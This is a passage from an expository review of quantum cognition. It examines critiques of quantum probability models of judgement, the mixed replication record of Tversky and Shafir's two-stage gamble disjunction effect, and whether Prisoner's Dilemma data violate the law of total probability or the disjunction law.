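Experiments support this pattern. In *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*, Costello and Watts review studies in which people estimated the probabilities of weather, diseases and political events. In two of their own experiments, the first combination averaged close to zero for each of 16 pairs of events. Across 498 sets of individual estimates, the sum of the two positive terms and the sum of the two negative terms correlated at 0.82. The splitting rules gave positive averages of similar size for both ways of splitting. The cancellation is only approximate if people misread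 combinations of events slightly more often than single events, as Costello and colleagues also assume. That extra error is part of their explanation of the judgements about Linda.

The results are harder to reconcile with the quantum model. In that model, if someone considers rain first and then wind, the probabilities of "rain and wind" and "rain and no wind" must add up to exactly the probability of rain. At least one of the two splitting rules should therefore hold, but Costello and colleagues found that people broke both. Reports of quantum probabilities could be noisy too, which would also raise both sums by *d*. But if the questions were incompatible, interference would affect only one of the sums, so the two would generally differ. The observed averages were similar.

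Noise cannot replace the idea that answering changes the mind. In Costello and Watts's noise model, giving an estimate does not change memory, so the model by itself is Bayesian and cannot produce question order effects. To explain these effects, they add priming, in which the first question influences the answer to the second.

### Whether quantum models explain anything

Michael Lee and Wolf Vanpaemel, in a commentary published with Pothos and Busemeyer's 2013 article, argue that even when quantum models fit the data, they describe the effects of context without explaining them. Their argument comes from the physicist Edwin Jaynes. Suppose an effect E never occurs without a condition C, but C does not always lead to E. The natural conclusion is that some other factor, F, is also involved. A classical modeller replaces P(E | C) with P(E | C, F) and tries to find out what F is. If people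 give a different opinion of Gore when asked about Clinton first, then the earlier question has introduced a factor that the researcher should identify.

Lee and Vanpaemel say that quantum theory has no such factor to look for. They compare the difference to that between lacking the measurements needed to predict a coin toss and believing that no measurements could ever be enough. They also object to using superposition to represent the ambivalence of everyday thought, because a model should make confused thinking clearer and need not be indefinite itself. They use the quantum account of Linda to illustrate the gap between mathematics and psychology. The projection onto the "feminist" subspace is exact, but its psychological interpretation is only that some kind of abstraction makes people lose details about her. They conclude that such models are "formal exercises that might produce impressive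 fits to data".

Pothos and Busemeyer (2013), in *Quantum principles in psychology*, reply that classical models are no more deterministic than quantum ones. A classical model may give the probability that someone who trusts Clinton will also trust Gore, but what settles that person's opinion is "as mysterious" as in a quantum model. In quantum theory, the state changes deterministically while a person thinks, and chance enters only when they answer. A superposition also carries information, because a state that is indefinite about one question can be definite about another, and its position relative to every subspace determines the probabilities.

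In their main reply, proponents of quantum models argue that a classical modeller has to add a parameter for order effects after seeing the data, whereas in a quantum model these effects follow from the angle between two subspaces.

This reply answers the objection about determinism better than the objection about explanation. The angle between "Clinton is honest" and "Gore is honest" relates the two opinions, but a psychologist cannot learn from it whether people compare the two men, recall a scandal or want to seem consistent. The classical alternative is no better if F only means "the Clinton question came first", because P(E | C, F) then gives a separate percentage for each order, as the three-state table does. The classical account becomes an explanation only when someone identifies a process and tests it separately.

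Other commentators on the 2013 article asked quantum theorists for this kind of work. Bradley Love suggested treating projections as mental operations that take time, have limited capacity and change as children develop. Julian Marewski and Ulrich Hoffrage pointed out that models of simple decision rules already predict reaction times, eye movements and what information people look up. Such evidence could distinguish between two theories that predict the same answers.

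### Why the contest is about constrained models

Proponents of quantum cognition respond to Tull and Ozawa's theorem by arguing that a model that can fit any data makes no predictions. This argument extends Pothos and Busemeyer's earlier point that the axioms of a probability theory restrict a model in advance.

In the invented polls, 45% said yes twice and 30% said no twice when the mayor came first, so 75% gave the same answer to both questions. When the deputy came first, the figures were 52% and 28%, for a total of 80%. These results violate the QQ equality, so no projection model can produce them, but the three-state classical model fits them perfectly. Real polls like these would refute the projection model but not the three-state model, so real polls that satisfy the equality support only the projection model.

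The argument also limits what quantum theorists can claim. A phase chosen to match one interference effect is little better as evidence than an entry in the three-state table. General quantum instruments are no more restrictive than general classical ones, since they can imitate any classical model. The quantum account's predictions come from restricting measurements to projections, but this restriction also prevents it from producing both order effects and reliably repeated answers.

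If a projection model explained a large set of data with very few parameters, Tull and Ozawa write, that would be compelling evidence for using it, even though a classical model of the same data must exist. To exclude classical models altogether, they argue, researchers would need evidence from judgements that people make side by side and that violate a Bell inequality. For answers given in sequence, the useful comparison is between projection models and classical models that specify in advance how an answer changes the mind or how errors enter a report. Bayesian models without noise or priming are too easy to beat, and Markov models with a free parameter for every percentage can fit any result.

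## The two-stage gamble and its replications

Many quantum models of choice draw on one experiment, the two-stage gamble. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir published it in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* (1992) as a test of the sure-thing principle, without reference to quantum theory. In 2006 Busemeyer and two colleagues suggested that the result might be an interference effect. Several groups have since repeated the experiment, and most did not clearly reproduce Tversky and Shafir's result.

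### The original experiment

Tversky and Shafir asked students at Stanford University to imagine that they had just played a game with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and that they could now play it again. Ninety-eight students made this choice three times. The first time, they learned that they had won the first game. A week later they learned that they had lost it, and ten days after that they had to choose without knowing the result. Another 213 students, in three groups of 71, made the choice only once. Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos (2020), in *The Disjunction Effect in two-stage simulated gambles*, give the percentages who chose to play again:

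| | After a win | After a loss | Result unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 98 students each time | 69% | 59% | 36% |
| Three groups of 71 students | 69% | 57% | 38% |

In both designs, most students accepted the second gamble after a known win and after a known loss in the first, but most refused when they did not know the result. The group rates therefore show a disjunction effect. Carry-over cannot explain the effect in the three-group version, because those students had given no earlier answers.

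In the within-subject version, 40 students accepted both after a win and after a loss. By the sure-thing principle, all 40 should also have accepted when the result was unknown, but 26 refused. This count adds almost nothing to the group rates as evidence that individuals broke the principle, because people do not always choose the same way twice. Suppose every student had decided at random each time, with a 69% chance of accepting after a win, 59% after a loss and 36% when the result was unknown. Then 0.69 × 0.59 × 0.64, or 26%, would have accepted both known bets and refused the unknown one, which is about 26 students. The other seven combinations of answers also occurred about as often as this calculation predicts. Broekaert and colleagues make a similar but more general objection. They treat each choice as the chance result of an underlying tendency, so one set of three choices cannot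 show whether a person is consistent.

Tversky and Shafir also gave 87 students all three questions on one page, with the unknown-result question last, and the drop in acceptance disappeared. According to Broekaert and colleagues, these students even accepted the second bet more often when the first result was unknown than after either a known win or a known loss.

### Reasons for playing again

Tversky and Shafir explained this finding by people's reasons for accepting the second gamble. Someone who has won the first can afford to risk part of the winnings, and someone who has lost has a chance to make up the loss. Someone who does not know the outcome may refuse for lack of a clear reason, even though one of these two must apply. People could avoid this by working out what they would do in each case, but Tversky and Shafir suggest that they are often reluctant to do so. When the questions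 are on a single page, students have just written that they would accept either way, so they can easily see that the unknown outcome does not matter.

Tversky and Shafir also derived the effect from prospect theory, an account of risky choice that Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had published in 1979. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Each further dollar matters less than the one before, and losses weigh more than equal gains. In the form that Broekaert and colleagues describe, a gain of *x* dollars has the value *x*ᵃ and a loss of *x* dollars has the value −*x*ᵇ, where *a* is smaller than *b* and both are below 1. Take *a* = 0.65 and *b* = 0.75 as an illustration:

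| First game | Possible totals after playing again | Value of playing again | Value of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won | +$400 or +$100 | 34.5 | 31.3 |
| Lost | +$100 or −$200 | −16.6 | −31.6 |
| Unknown | +$200 or −$100 | −0.2 | 0 |

People who know the result of the first game add it to the possible outcomes of the second, and playing again then has a higher value than stopping, whether they won or lost. People who do not know the result cannot add it, so they judge the second game on its own. Its possible loss then slightly outweighs its possible gain.

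The refusal in the last row is marginal, and other exponents would turn it into an acceptance. Under the theory, playing again is also more attractive after a loss than after a win, but the Stanford students accepted more often after a win.

### Replications in Austria, Kansas, Russia and India

Kühberger, Komunska and Perner (2001), in *The Disjunction Effect*, repeated the gamble in Salzburg. They used the original stakes converted into Austrian schillings, lower stakes with separate groups, lower stakes with the same people in every condition, and real money. None of these versions produced a significant disjunction effect in the group rates. In the real-money version, the researchers led students to believe they were risking their own money, then cancelled the debts. The students behaved much as they did with imaginary money, although people who agree to such an experiment may like risk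 more than most.

The within-subject version had only 35 participants. Adding up the response patterns that Broekaert and colleagues tabulate shows that 80% accepted after a win, 37% after a loss and 43% when the result was unknown. Tversky and Shafir's explanation concerns people who would accept either way, so this sample was a poor test of it, because most participants refused after a loss. Participants also saw the conditions close together, which should help them see that the missing result makes no difference. The versions with separate groups are stronger evidence against the original finding because they avoid carry-over between conditions.

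According to Gelastopoulos and Le Mens, Lambdin and Burdsal (2007) objected in *The disjunction effect reexamined* to inferring individual inconsistency from group rates. They proposed counting only people who accept the second bet both after a win and after a loss, and argued that by this standard the Salzburg results might be significant after all. The within-subject version had 13 such people, three of whom refused the second bet when the outcome of the first was unknown.

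Lambdin and Burdsal also ran their own version with 55 people at Wichita State University in Kansas. The acceptance rates for the second bet were 64% after a win, 47% after a loss and 38% when the first result was unknown. Of the 21 people who accepted after both a win and a loss, nine refused when the result was unknown. Some of them may have been careless or undecided, but that could also produce the opposite switch, and only one of the 15 people who refused after both a win and a loss accepted when the result was unknown. The difference suggests that not knowing did put some people off, but it rests on very few people.

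Acceptance rates also vary greatly between populations. In *Quantum Phase Stability in Human Cognition*, Surov, Pilkevich and colleagues (2019) offered the gamble to students at a technical high school in Saint Petersburg to test whether the angle θ in the interference term is the same in every culture. Only 30% accepted after a win and 24% after a loss. Quantum modellers often represent not knowing the result as an equal superposition of "won" and "lost", as in *Modeling Human Decision-making* (2018), and choose the angle that matches the observed rate. *Brainwave Phase Stability* (2022) gives an angle of about 113 degrees for the three groups of 71 students in the original experiment.

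Surov and colleagues observed that the angles from six earlier results lay within 20 degrees of one another. They put the odds of this at less than 1 in 500,000 if each angle were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 180 degrees. That figure assumes the 20-degree range was chosen in advance, and the odds are about 1 in 11,000 if the range may lie anywhere. More importantly, there is no reason to expect the angles to be spread evenly. The angle is 90 degrees whenever the acceptance rate for an unknown result equals the average of the two rates for known results, and it stays near 90 degrees if the rate differs moderately from that average. Similar angles are therefore not evidence that the effect recurs. The within-subject experiment in Salzburg gives an angle of 107 degrees, even though its group rates show no disjunction effect.

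Mukhopadhyay, Nagaraj and Roy (2017), in *New Empirical Evidence on Disjunction Effect and Cultural Dependence*, ran the gamble with 101 engineering students in Bengaluru. The students guessed the result of a coin toss for a stake and then decided whether to guess again for double the stake. Of those who knew the result of the first toss, 76% accepted after a win and 58% after a loss. Of the 31 who did not know it, 55% accepted, one student fewer than if they had accepted at the 58% rate.

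They nevertheless report a disjunction effect among women and none among men. Among the women, nine out of 17 (53%) accepted after a loss and seven out of 17 (41%) accepted when the result was unknown. They compare each rate with 50% and note that only some of the rates differ significantly from it. Two rates can fall on opposite sides of a significance threshold without differing significantly from each other, especially when the groups are this small. The experiment therefore can't show whether the effect depends on gender or culture.

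### The gamble and the holiday

Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Replication*, repeated both problems from Tversky and Shafir's article in a much larger study of 890 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the "paying to know" problem, participants imagine that they have just taken an exam and can buy a cheap holiday. They may buy it, turn it down, or pay a small fee to keep the offer open until they know whether they have passed. Someone who would buy the holiday whether they had passed or failed has no need to pay the fee.

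Ziano and colleagues measured both effects by Cramér's V, which is 0 if the condition makes no difference to the answers and 1 if it determines them completely:

| Problem | Original effect (95% interval) | Replication (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage gamble | 0.26 (0.14 to 0.39) | 0.11 (−0.07 to 0.20) |
| Paying to know | 0.22 (0.14 to 0.32) | 0.30 (0.24 to 0.37) |

The holiday result replicated and was, if anything, stronger. The gamble result did not replicate, although the interval is wide enough to allow a small effect. These figures come from participants who each saw one version of a problem. Ziano and colleagues randomly assigned others to see every version and found very similar results.

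The holiday problem supports Tversky and Shafir's idea that people like to have a definite reason before they act. It is less useful for defending the gamble result, because it lets people postpone the decision, while the gamble only lets them play or refuse. A person may pay the fee to avoid choosing now, or because they do not trust their guess about how they will feel after failing the exam.

### Five stakes and two orders

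The study by Broekaert and colleagues is the most detailed. Two of its three authors are leading proponents of quantum cognition. The team also used Mechanical Turk and imaginary money, but varied the stakes. The possible win ranged from $50 to $400, and the possible loss was always half as large. Every bet therefore favoured the player, so someone who cared only about the average return would accept them all.

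In their first experiment, 118 participants faced only known results, 114 faced only unknown results, and 94 faced both in random order. These counts exclude people who failed an attention check. The group that faced both showed no disjunction effect in its acceptance rates at any stake. Comparing the other two groups suggested an effect in the opposite direction. At the lowest stake, 68% accepted after a win, 71% after a loss and 87% when the result was unknown. This increase was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing five stakes.

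The second experiment tested whether the order mattered. One block contained all the bets where the result of the earlier game was known, and another contained all those where it was unknown. Each block also included five single bets with no earlier game, to measure the participant's attitude to risk. Of the 1,119 people with complete records, 822 passed both attention checks. Of these, 407 started with the known results and 415 with the unknown ones.

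The people who began with known results showed no disjunction effect as a group, since their acceptance rate for unknown results lay between the rates for wins and losses. At every stake, the people who began with unknown results accepted a second bet more often when the first result was unknown than after a known win or a known loss. This increase was statistically significant (p = 0.000006).

Broekaert and colleagues then divided the participants by how many of the ten single bets they had accepted. They called the 393 people who accepted all ten "less risk averse" and the other 429 "more risk averse". Among the more risk averse, the order of the blocks had a strong effect. Those who saw unknown results first accepted the unknown bets more often than the known ones, while those who saw known results first accepted the unknown bets slightly less often, as in the original experiment. The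 less risk averse people showed no significant shift.

The rise among the more risk averse is well supported, with p-values of 0.0002 or less compared with both wins and losses. The drop is not well supported, because its p-value was 0.045 by one test and 0.062 after a correction for the many participants who had the same score in both conditions, and it appeared in only one of four subgroups. The single bets used to measure risk aversion were also mixed in with the others, so any mood or habit the blocks produced could have influenced both that measure and the choices it was meant to explain.

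An order effect cannot account for the original three-group result, but it makes Tversky and Shafir's explanation less convincing. If people refuse the unknown bet because they have not thought about what they would do after a win or a loss, the drop in acceptance should be largest when the unknown bet comes first. Broekaert and colleagues found a rise in that order, and a slight drop when people had just decided what to do after a win and after a loss.

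Prospect theory also wrongly predicts the effect of raising the stakes. If every amount in the bet doubles, the advantage of playing again after a win grows by a factor of 2ᵃ, so the theory predicts that more people will accept after a win. It predicts the same after a loss. In the experiment, fewer people accepted at higher stakes. But as the theory predicts, these participants accepted more often after a loss than after a win, unlike the Stanford students.

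### How robust the effect is

The table compares response patterns from the within-subject studies. For the online study, it gives the rates at the original stakes of $200 and $100. The last column covers only the people who accepted after both a win and a loss.

| Study | People | After a win | After a loss | Unknown | Accepted both known bets but refused the unknown one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
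| Stanford, 1992 | 98 | 69% | 59% | 36% | 65% |
| Salzburg, 2001 | 35 | 80% | 37% | 43% | 23% |
| Wichita, 2007 | 55 | 64% | 47% | 38% | 43% |
| Online, 2020, random order | 94 | 45% | 66% | 60% | 18% |
| Online, 2020, known first | 407 | 60% | 73% | 67% | 18% |
| Online, 2020, unknown first | 415 | 58% | 65% | 70% | 17% |

The acceptance rate when the result was unknown fell below the rates after a known win and a known loss only in the Stanford and Wichita studies. At Stanford, 65% of the people who accepted the second bet after both known results refused it when the result was unknown (last column). The refusal rate among all students was about the same, at 64%, so accepting after both known results did not help predict this choice. In every later study, people who accepted after both known results were much less likely than the others to refuse when the result was unknown. The longer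 gaps between questions at Stanford may explain part of this difference.

Broekaert and colleagues found no evidence that people broke the sure-thing principle itself. Some people did choose inconsistently, and about one in six of those who accepted both known bets refused the unknown one. But switches in the other direction were proportionally at least as common. Among people who refused both known bets, 28% accepted the unknown one when known results came first, and 44% did when unknown results came first. One would expect both kinds of inconsistency from people who are unsure whether they want to gamble.

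The drop in group rates is therefore not a robust effect. It was large in two samples from one research team, but the closest replications with separate groups, in Salzburg and online, did not reproduce it. The students of 1992 may have differed from later participants, perhaps in how willing they were to gamble with money they had just won, but nobody has identified such a difference and used it to reproduce the effect. The rise that Broekaert and colleagues found is statistically much stronger than their drop, but it comes from one study and nobody had predicted it.

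Writers who model the gamble often describe its replications more favourably. *Modeling Human Decision-making* describes them as "finding systematic deviations from classicality". FORRT's entry on *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, in a public atlas of replications, lists only the study by Ziano and colleagues and classes its outcome as mixed. That label is accurate for the article as a whole but hides the gamble effect's failure to replicate. Some later work uses existing data. *Brainwave Phase Stability* fits a quantum model to the published acceptance rates. *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks* uses an older experiment by Rachel Barkan and Busemeyer, in which 100 people planned their second bet and then chose again after seeing the first result. That task tests whether people stick to a plan, and it does not include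 a choice made without any knowledge of the first result.

### Three models of the same choices

Even if the original drop is unreliable, the 2020 data contain a clear pattern that a model should explain. Broekaert and colleagues compared three models, each with nine adjustable parameters. They fitted each model to 30 acceptance rates, one for every combination of five stakes, three states of knowledge and two orders, and did so separately for the more and the less risk-averse participants.

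Five of the nine numbers have the same role in all three models. Two set how attractive the second bet is after a win and how this changes with the stake. Two more do the same for a loss, and the fifth sets how strongly choices respond to these values. The models differ in how they combine the values when the result is unknown.

The logistic model takes a weighted average of the second gamble's attractiveness after a win and after a loss, and converts it into a probability of accepting using an S-shaped curve. It includes no mental process that unfolds over time. Its other four parameters are the weights, which can change with the order of the blocks.

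The Markov model has four states, because a person may believe they won or lost and may lean towards playing or stopping. Random moves towards playing are more likely when the bet is attractive. One parameter sets how often people switch between thinking about a win and thinking about a loss. Two others set how fully they take in the stated result in each block, and the last sets how the first block influences their starting point in the second when the result is unknown.

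The quantum model uses the same four possibilities but assigns them amplitudes, which change continuously while the person decides. When unknown results come second, the starting state is a superposition of the states for a win and a loss, and the ninth number is the phase between them. Interference can then push the acceptance rate above or below both of the rates for known results.

Broekaert and colleagues measured each model's misfit with a statistic called G, so a lower G means a better fit. All the models have the same number of parameters, so the usual penalty for complexity does not affect their ranking.

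| Model | Misfit, less risk averse | Misfit, more risk averse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 62.15 | 61.00 | 123.15 |
| Markov | 70.96 | 52.77 | 123.73 |
| Quantum | 18.96 | 23.23 | 42.19 |

A correct model would score roughly 21 in each group, the number of rates minus the number of parameters. The quantum model scores close to 21 in both groups, so it fits the data well in absolute terms, not just better than the other two models. Their scores are much further from 21 than chance would explain.

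Broekaert and colleagues conclude that, at least in some cases, quantum principles "are required for a satisfactory explanation of decision behavior". The comparison does not establish this, because neither the Markov model nor the logistic model could have produced the rise in acceptance that appeared when unknown results came first. In the Markov model, the starting state for an unknown result is an average of the starting states for a win and a loss, and the random moves that follow preserve averages. The predicted acceptance rate therefore has to lie between the two known rates, whatever values the nine numbers take. The logistic model has the same restriction.

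Ordinary probability does not impose this restriction. A Markov model could give people a separate starting state for a result they have not heard, in which they lean more towards playing than the average of the other two starting states would imply. Broekaert and colleagues offer a tentative explanation of the order effect that would suit such a model and does not require superposition. Unlike people who begin with unknown results, those who begin with known results have already read about several losses before the later bets, and the more risk averse among them may carry the memory of those losses into those bets.

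## Whether the disjunction effect breaks the law of total probability

The gamble is one of two experiments that quantum modellers usually cite against the law of total probability. The other is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each decide, without consulting the other, whether to cooperate or defect. Pothos and Busemeyer (2009), in *A quantum probability explanation for violations of 'rational' decision theory*, give an example in which a player earns these points:

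| | Opponent defects | Opponent cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Player defects | 10 | 25 |
| Player cooperates | 5 | 20 |

Defecting earns 5 more points than cooperating, whatever the opponent does. Yet the players get only 10 points each if both defect, but 20 each if both cooperate.

Shafir and Tversky (1992) used games of this kind to test the sure-thing principle in *Thinking through uncertainty*. According to *Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence* (2023), eighty people played a series of games without feedback, each against a different unknown opponent. Every game came in three versions, and players defected 97% of the time when they knew the opponent had defected, 84% when they knew the opponent had cooperated, and 63% when they did not know the opponent's move. Shafir and Tversky concluded that people who face uncertainty often fail to think through each possibility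 in turn.

The argument against ordinary probability takes one line. If *w* is the chance that the opponent defects, the law of total probability seems to require that

0.63 = *w* × 0.97 + (1 − *w*) × 0.84

The right-hand side lies between 0.84 and 0.97 for every possible *w*, and solving the equation gives a "probability" of about −1.6.

### A quantum model of belief and action

Pothos and Busemeyer model a player whose belief about the opponent and intention to act develop together. The state has four amplitudes, one for each combination of a belief and an action. They start out as follows:

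| Belief about the opponent, and intended action | Move unknown | Opponent defected | Opponent cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent defects, player defects | 1/2 | 1/√2 | 0 |
| Opponent defects, player cooperates | 1/2 | 1/√2 | 0 |
| Opponent cooperates, player defects | 1/2 | 0 | 1/√2 |
| Opponent cooperates, player cooperates | 1/2 | 0 | 1/√2 |

The first column is the sum of the other two, divided by √2. A player who does not know the opponent's move is therefore in a superposition of the two states that correspond to knowing it.

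The player then thinks about the payoffs, which rotates the state towards defecting. A number μ, which grows with the advantage of defecting, sets the strength of this rotation. The probability of defecting rises from one half to a peak of

1/2 + μ / (1 + μ²)

and would then fall and rise again indefinitely. Pothos and Busemeyer assume that people decide by the first peak, after about two seconds. This rotation acts separately on each belief, so the two halves of the state never mix. On its own, it makes the defection rate for an unknown move exactly the average of the two informed rates.

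A second rotation, of strength γ, represents cognitive dissonance, people's tendency to adjust their beliefs to fit their actions. For example, someone who means to cooperate comes to think that the opponent will too. This rotation moves amplitude from one belief to the other, so the routes to "defect" through the two beliefs can now interfere. With μ = 0.51 and γ = 2.09, the model gives defection rates of 81% after a known defection, 65% after known cooperation and 57% when the opponent's move is unknown. The average of the first two is 73%, so the interference term is −0.16.

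Pothos and Busemeyer compare this with a Markov model that has the same four combinations and the same two influences. In the Markov model, an uninformed player starts out in one of the two informed states. They prove that the rate for an unknown move therefore always lies between the rates for the two known moves, as it does in the later Markov model of the gamble.

The quantum model predicts plausible actions but implausible beliefs. *A Generalized Quantum-Inspired Decision Making Model for Intelligent Agent* uses the same values of μ and γ to calculate the final probabilities for a player who knows that the opponent defected. These imply a 39% chance that the player ends up believing the opponent cooperated. For a player who does not know the opponent's move, the same equations give a 36% chance of cooperating while expecting defection and only an 8% chance of cooperating while expecting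 cooperation. Most cooperators would therefore expect the opponent to defect, the opposite of the wishful thinking that the second rotation represents.

### Informing and conditioning

Gelastopoulos and Le Mens argue that the disjunction effect does not break the law of total probability, because telling people an outcome is different from conditioning on it. Conditioning on a win means selecting, within one experiment, the cases in which the first bet won, which changes nobody's behaviour. Telling people that they have won is an intervention in the experiment, and they may behave differently as a result. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens connect this with Pearl's work on causality, which distinguishes observing a condition from bringing it about.

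Their example is the population in which half the people play again only if they know they have won, and the other half only if they know they have lost. If each half wins its first bet half the time, there are four equal groups:

| A quarter of the cases each | If they learn the result | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Plays only after a known win; won | play | decline |
| Plays only after a known win; lost | decline | decline |
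| Plays only after a known loss; won | decline | decline |
| Plays only after a known loss; lost | play | decline |
| Share who play | 50% | 0% |

Each column has its own probability distribution, and the law holds in both. Among people who learn the result, half of the winners and half of the losers play, and 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Among people who do not learn it, no winners and no losers play, and 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0. The only equation that fails takes its left-hand side from one column and its right-hand side from the other:

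P(play, uninformed) = P(win) × P(play | win, informed) + P(loss) × P(play | loss, informed)

Here the left-hand side is 0 and the right-hand side is 0.5. No axiom of probability connects the two distributions, and neither does the sure-thing principle, since everyone in the example obeys it.

The same reasoning applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players who do not know the opponent's move cannot respond to it, so their defection rate should be 63% whether the opponent actually defected or cooperated, and any weighted average of those two rates is also 63%.

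*More Causes Less Effect*, which takes a quantum approach, argues that the law fails even if the probabilities of the opponent's moves differ between the informed and uninformed conditions. This defence allows those probabilities, the weights in the average, to change, but Gelastopoulos and Le Mens object that the rates being averaged belong to a different distribution. The paper also accepts that a more complex classical equation, with more parameters and other motives, could apparently account for the choices.

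Gelastopoulos and Le Mens also call the drop in group rates "entirely irrelevant" to the study of decision making. This is too strong, because the equation that mixes the two columns is a reasonable psychological hypothesis, though not a law. It would hold if people who did not know an outcome settled on one possibility and acted as though they knew it. A drop below both informed rates refutes that hypothesis and the Markov model that Pothos and Busemeyer tested.

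### The disjunction law

Group rates can sometimes show that individuals have broken the sure-thing principle. Suppose that 90% of people would play after a known win and 80% after a known loss. Then 10% would refuse after a win and 20% after a loss, so at least 70% would play in both cases. Under the principle, those people should also play when the result is unknown, so a rate below 70% would mean that some of them had broken it.

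In general, let *x*_A be the share who act when they know that A happened, *x*_notA the share who act when they know that it did not, and *x*_U the share who act without knowing. The share who refuse in at least one of the informed cases is at most (1 − *x*_A) + (1 − *x*_notA). Everyone else acts in both, so

*x*_U ≥ *x*_A + *x*_notA − 1

The same argument applied to people who refuse gives 1 − *x*_U ≥ (1 − *x*_A) + (1 − *x*_notA) − 1, which simplifies to *x*_U ≤ *x*_A + *x*_notA. Together these bounds form what Gelastopoulos and Le Mens call the disjunction law:

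*x*_A + *x*_notA − 1 ≤ *x*_U ≤ *x*_A + *x*_notA

They also prove that no stricter test of the principle is possible with only the three group rates, because whenever the rates satisfy the law, some population of consistent people could have produced them.

The results of the original gamble with three separate groups satisfy the law of total probability. Since 69% played after a known win and 57% after a known loss, the law requires at least 69% + 57% − 100% = 26% to play when the result is unknown, and 38% did. A population in which 38% always play, 31% play only after a known win, 19% play only after a known loss and 12% never play would give exactly the observed rates without anyone breaking the sure-thing principle.

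The Prisoner's Dilemma rates do not satisfy the law. Since 0.97 + 0.84 − 1 = 0.81, at least 81% should have defected when the opponent's move was unknown, and only 63% did. Pothos and Busemeyer also list results from Li and Taplin (2002) and from Busemeyer, Matthew and Wang, who likewise told players the opponent's move:

| Study | Opponent defected | Opponent cooperated | Move unknown | Lowest rate the law allows |
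|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 97% | 84% | 63% | 81% |
| Li and Taplin | 83% | 66% | 60% | 49% |
| Busemeyer, Matthew and Wang | 91% | 84% | 66% | 75% |

Whether the disjunction effect breaks the law of total probability depends on the game. Under the law, if players don't know the other player's move, their defection rate should be no lower than the lower of the two rates when they do know it, and no higher than the higher one. *Introducing Quantum-Like Influence Diagrams for Violations of the Sure Thing Principle* (2018) gives separate figures for three of Li and Taplin's games. In two of them, the rate for an unknown move broke the law by falling below both known-move rates, by about 7 percentage points in one game and 14 in the other. In the third game it was 87%, which is lower than after known defection but the same as after known cooperation, so it is consistent with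 the law.

Shafir and Tversky's percentages are shares of trials, not people. The counting argument still works because each person played each game in all three versions, so we can count person-game pairs instead of people. Since several pairs come from the same person, the evidence is weaker than the same number of independent trials would provide. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain an 18-point gap.

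A more serious difficulty is that the law assumes each person has a fixed choice in each version of a game. Suppose instead that every player chooses at random, defecting with probability 0.97, 0.84 or 0.63 depending on the version. If preferring an option means choosing it more often than not, every player prefers defecting in all three versions. Nobody's preferences would then break the sure-thing principle, even though the group rates break the disjunction law. Not knowing the opponent's move would still weaken the preference for defecting, and a theory would still have to explain why.

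The disjunction law also limits the quantum model, which nobody designed to respect the sure-thing principle. In that model, the amplitude for cooperating without information is the sum of two parts, one from each informed state. If the informed cooperation rates are *q*₁ and *q*₂, and the starting state gives the two beliefs probabilities *w* and 1 − *w*, the probability of cooperating is largest when the parts point the same way:

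(√(*w* × *q*₁) + √((1 − *w*) × *q*₂))² ≤ *q*₁ + *q*₂

Shafir and Tversky's players cooperated 3% of the time after a known defection and 16% of the time after known cooperation. With equal starting probabilities, interference can raise cooperation to 16% at most, and with the most favourable ones to 19%. The observed rate was 37% when the other player's choice was unknown, so no choice of μ, γ or decision time can make the model fit the experiment it was meant to explain. Differences between players do not explain the gap, because the same limit applies to each player. *Quantum-like Description of Probabilistic Data from Shafir-Tversky Experiments* (2007) reports "hyperbolic" interference in these data, meaning interference larger than any angle between two amplitudes can produce.

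Pothos and Busemeyer did not run into this limit because they fitted their model to the averages of four studies, which were 84%, 66% and 55%. In one of those studies, by Rachel Croson, players guessed the opponent's move instead of learning it. Without her study, the averages are 90%, 78% and 63%, and the quantum model cannot predict less than 68% for the last figure. A quantum modeller could avoid the limit by letting informed and uninformed players think in different ways, but the same change would also let the Markov model fit the data.

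### Graded expectations

Nasu and Maruyama accept Gelastopoulos and Le Mens's argument if "the opponent defects" refers to what the opponent actually does. They object that the law is then trivial, since it holds whatever the players do and gives no insight into how they decide. They therefore take the phrase to describe what the player expects. On this reading, the standard argument assumes that every uninformed player is already certain the opponent will defect or certain the opponent will cooperate, and behaves just like someone who has been told so.

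Their own model drops this assumption. Each player has an expectation between 0 and 1 that the opponent will defect, and players with similar expectations form a group. Players near 0 defect at the rate observed after known cooperation, and players near 1 at the rate observed after a known defection. The experiment did not measure the rate for players in between, so the modeller can choose it. If 10% of players are at each extreme, the model matches Shafir and Tversky's data like this:

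| Expectation | Share of players | Share of them who defect |
|---|---|---|
| Sure that the opponent will cooperate | 10% | 84% |
| Unsure | 80% | 56% |
| Sure that the opponent will defect | 10% | 97% |
| All players | 100% | 63% |

The last row is the weighted average of the other three, as the law of total probability requires. Nasu and Maruyama prove that three groups are enough to match any three defection rates strictly between 0 and 1. One makes the two extreme groups small enough and then solves for the rate in the middle group. If *t* is the share of players at each extreme,

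middle rate = (*x*_U − *t* × (*x*_A + *x*_notA)) / (1 − 2*t*)

Their model can therefore match any three rates that a quantum model produces, but the quantum model cannot always match theirs because it must satisfy the disjunction law.

Because the model is so general, a good fit is not evidence for it, as with the Markov models that can reproduce any sequence of answers. The data also do not determine its parameters. The fit is still perfect if 5% of players are at each extreme instead of 10% and the middle group defects 60% of the time. The model shows that these three rates are consistent with ordinary probability, but it does not show that the players obeyed the sure-thing principle.

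The model also gives no reason why unsure players should defect less than players who are sure. Defecting earns 5 more points in either case, so it should be just as attractive to someone who is in doubt. Shafir and Tversky suggested a reason, which they called quasi-magical thinking. People sometimes act as if their own choice could influence the opponent's, although they know that it cannot. Suppose a player feels that the opponent will make the same choice as they do with probability *r*. In the example game, the two options then seem to be worth

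cooperating: 20*r* + 5(1 − *r*)

defecting: 10*r* + 25(1 − *r*)

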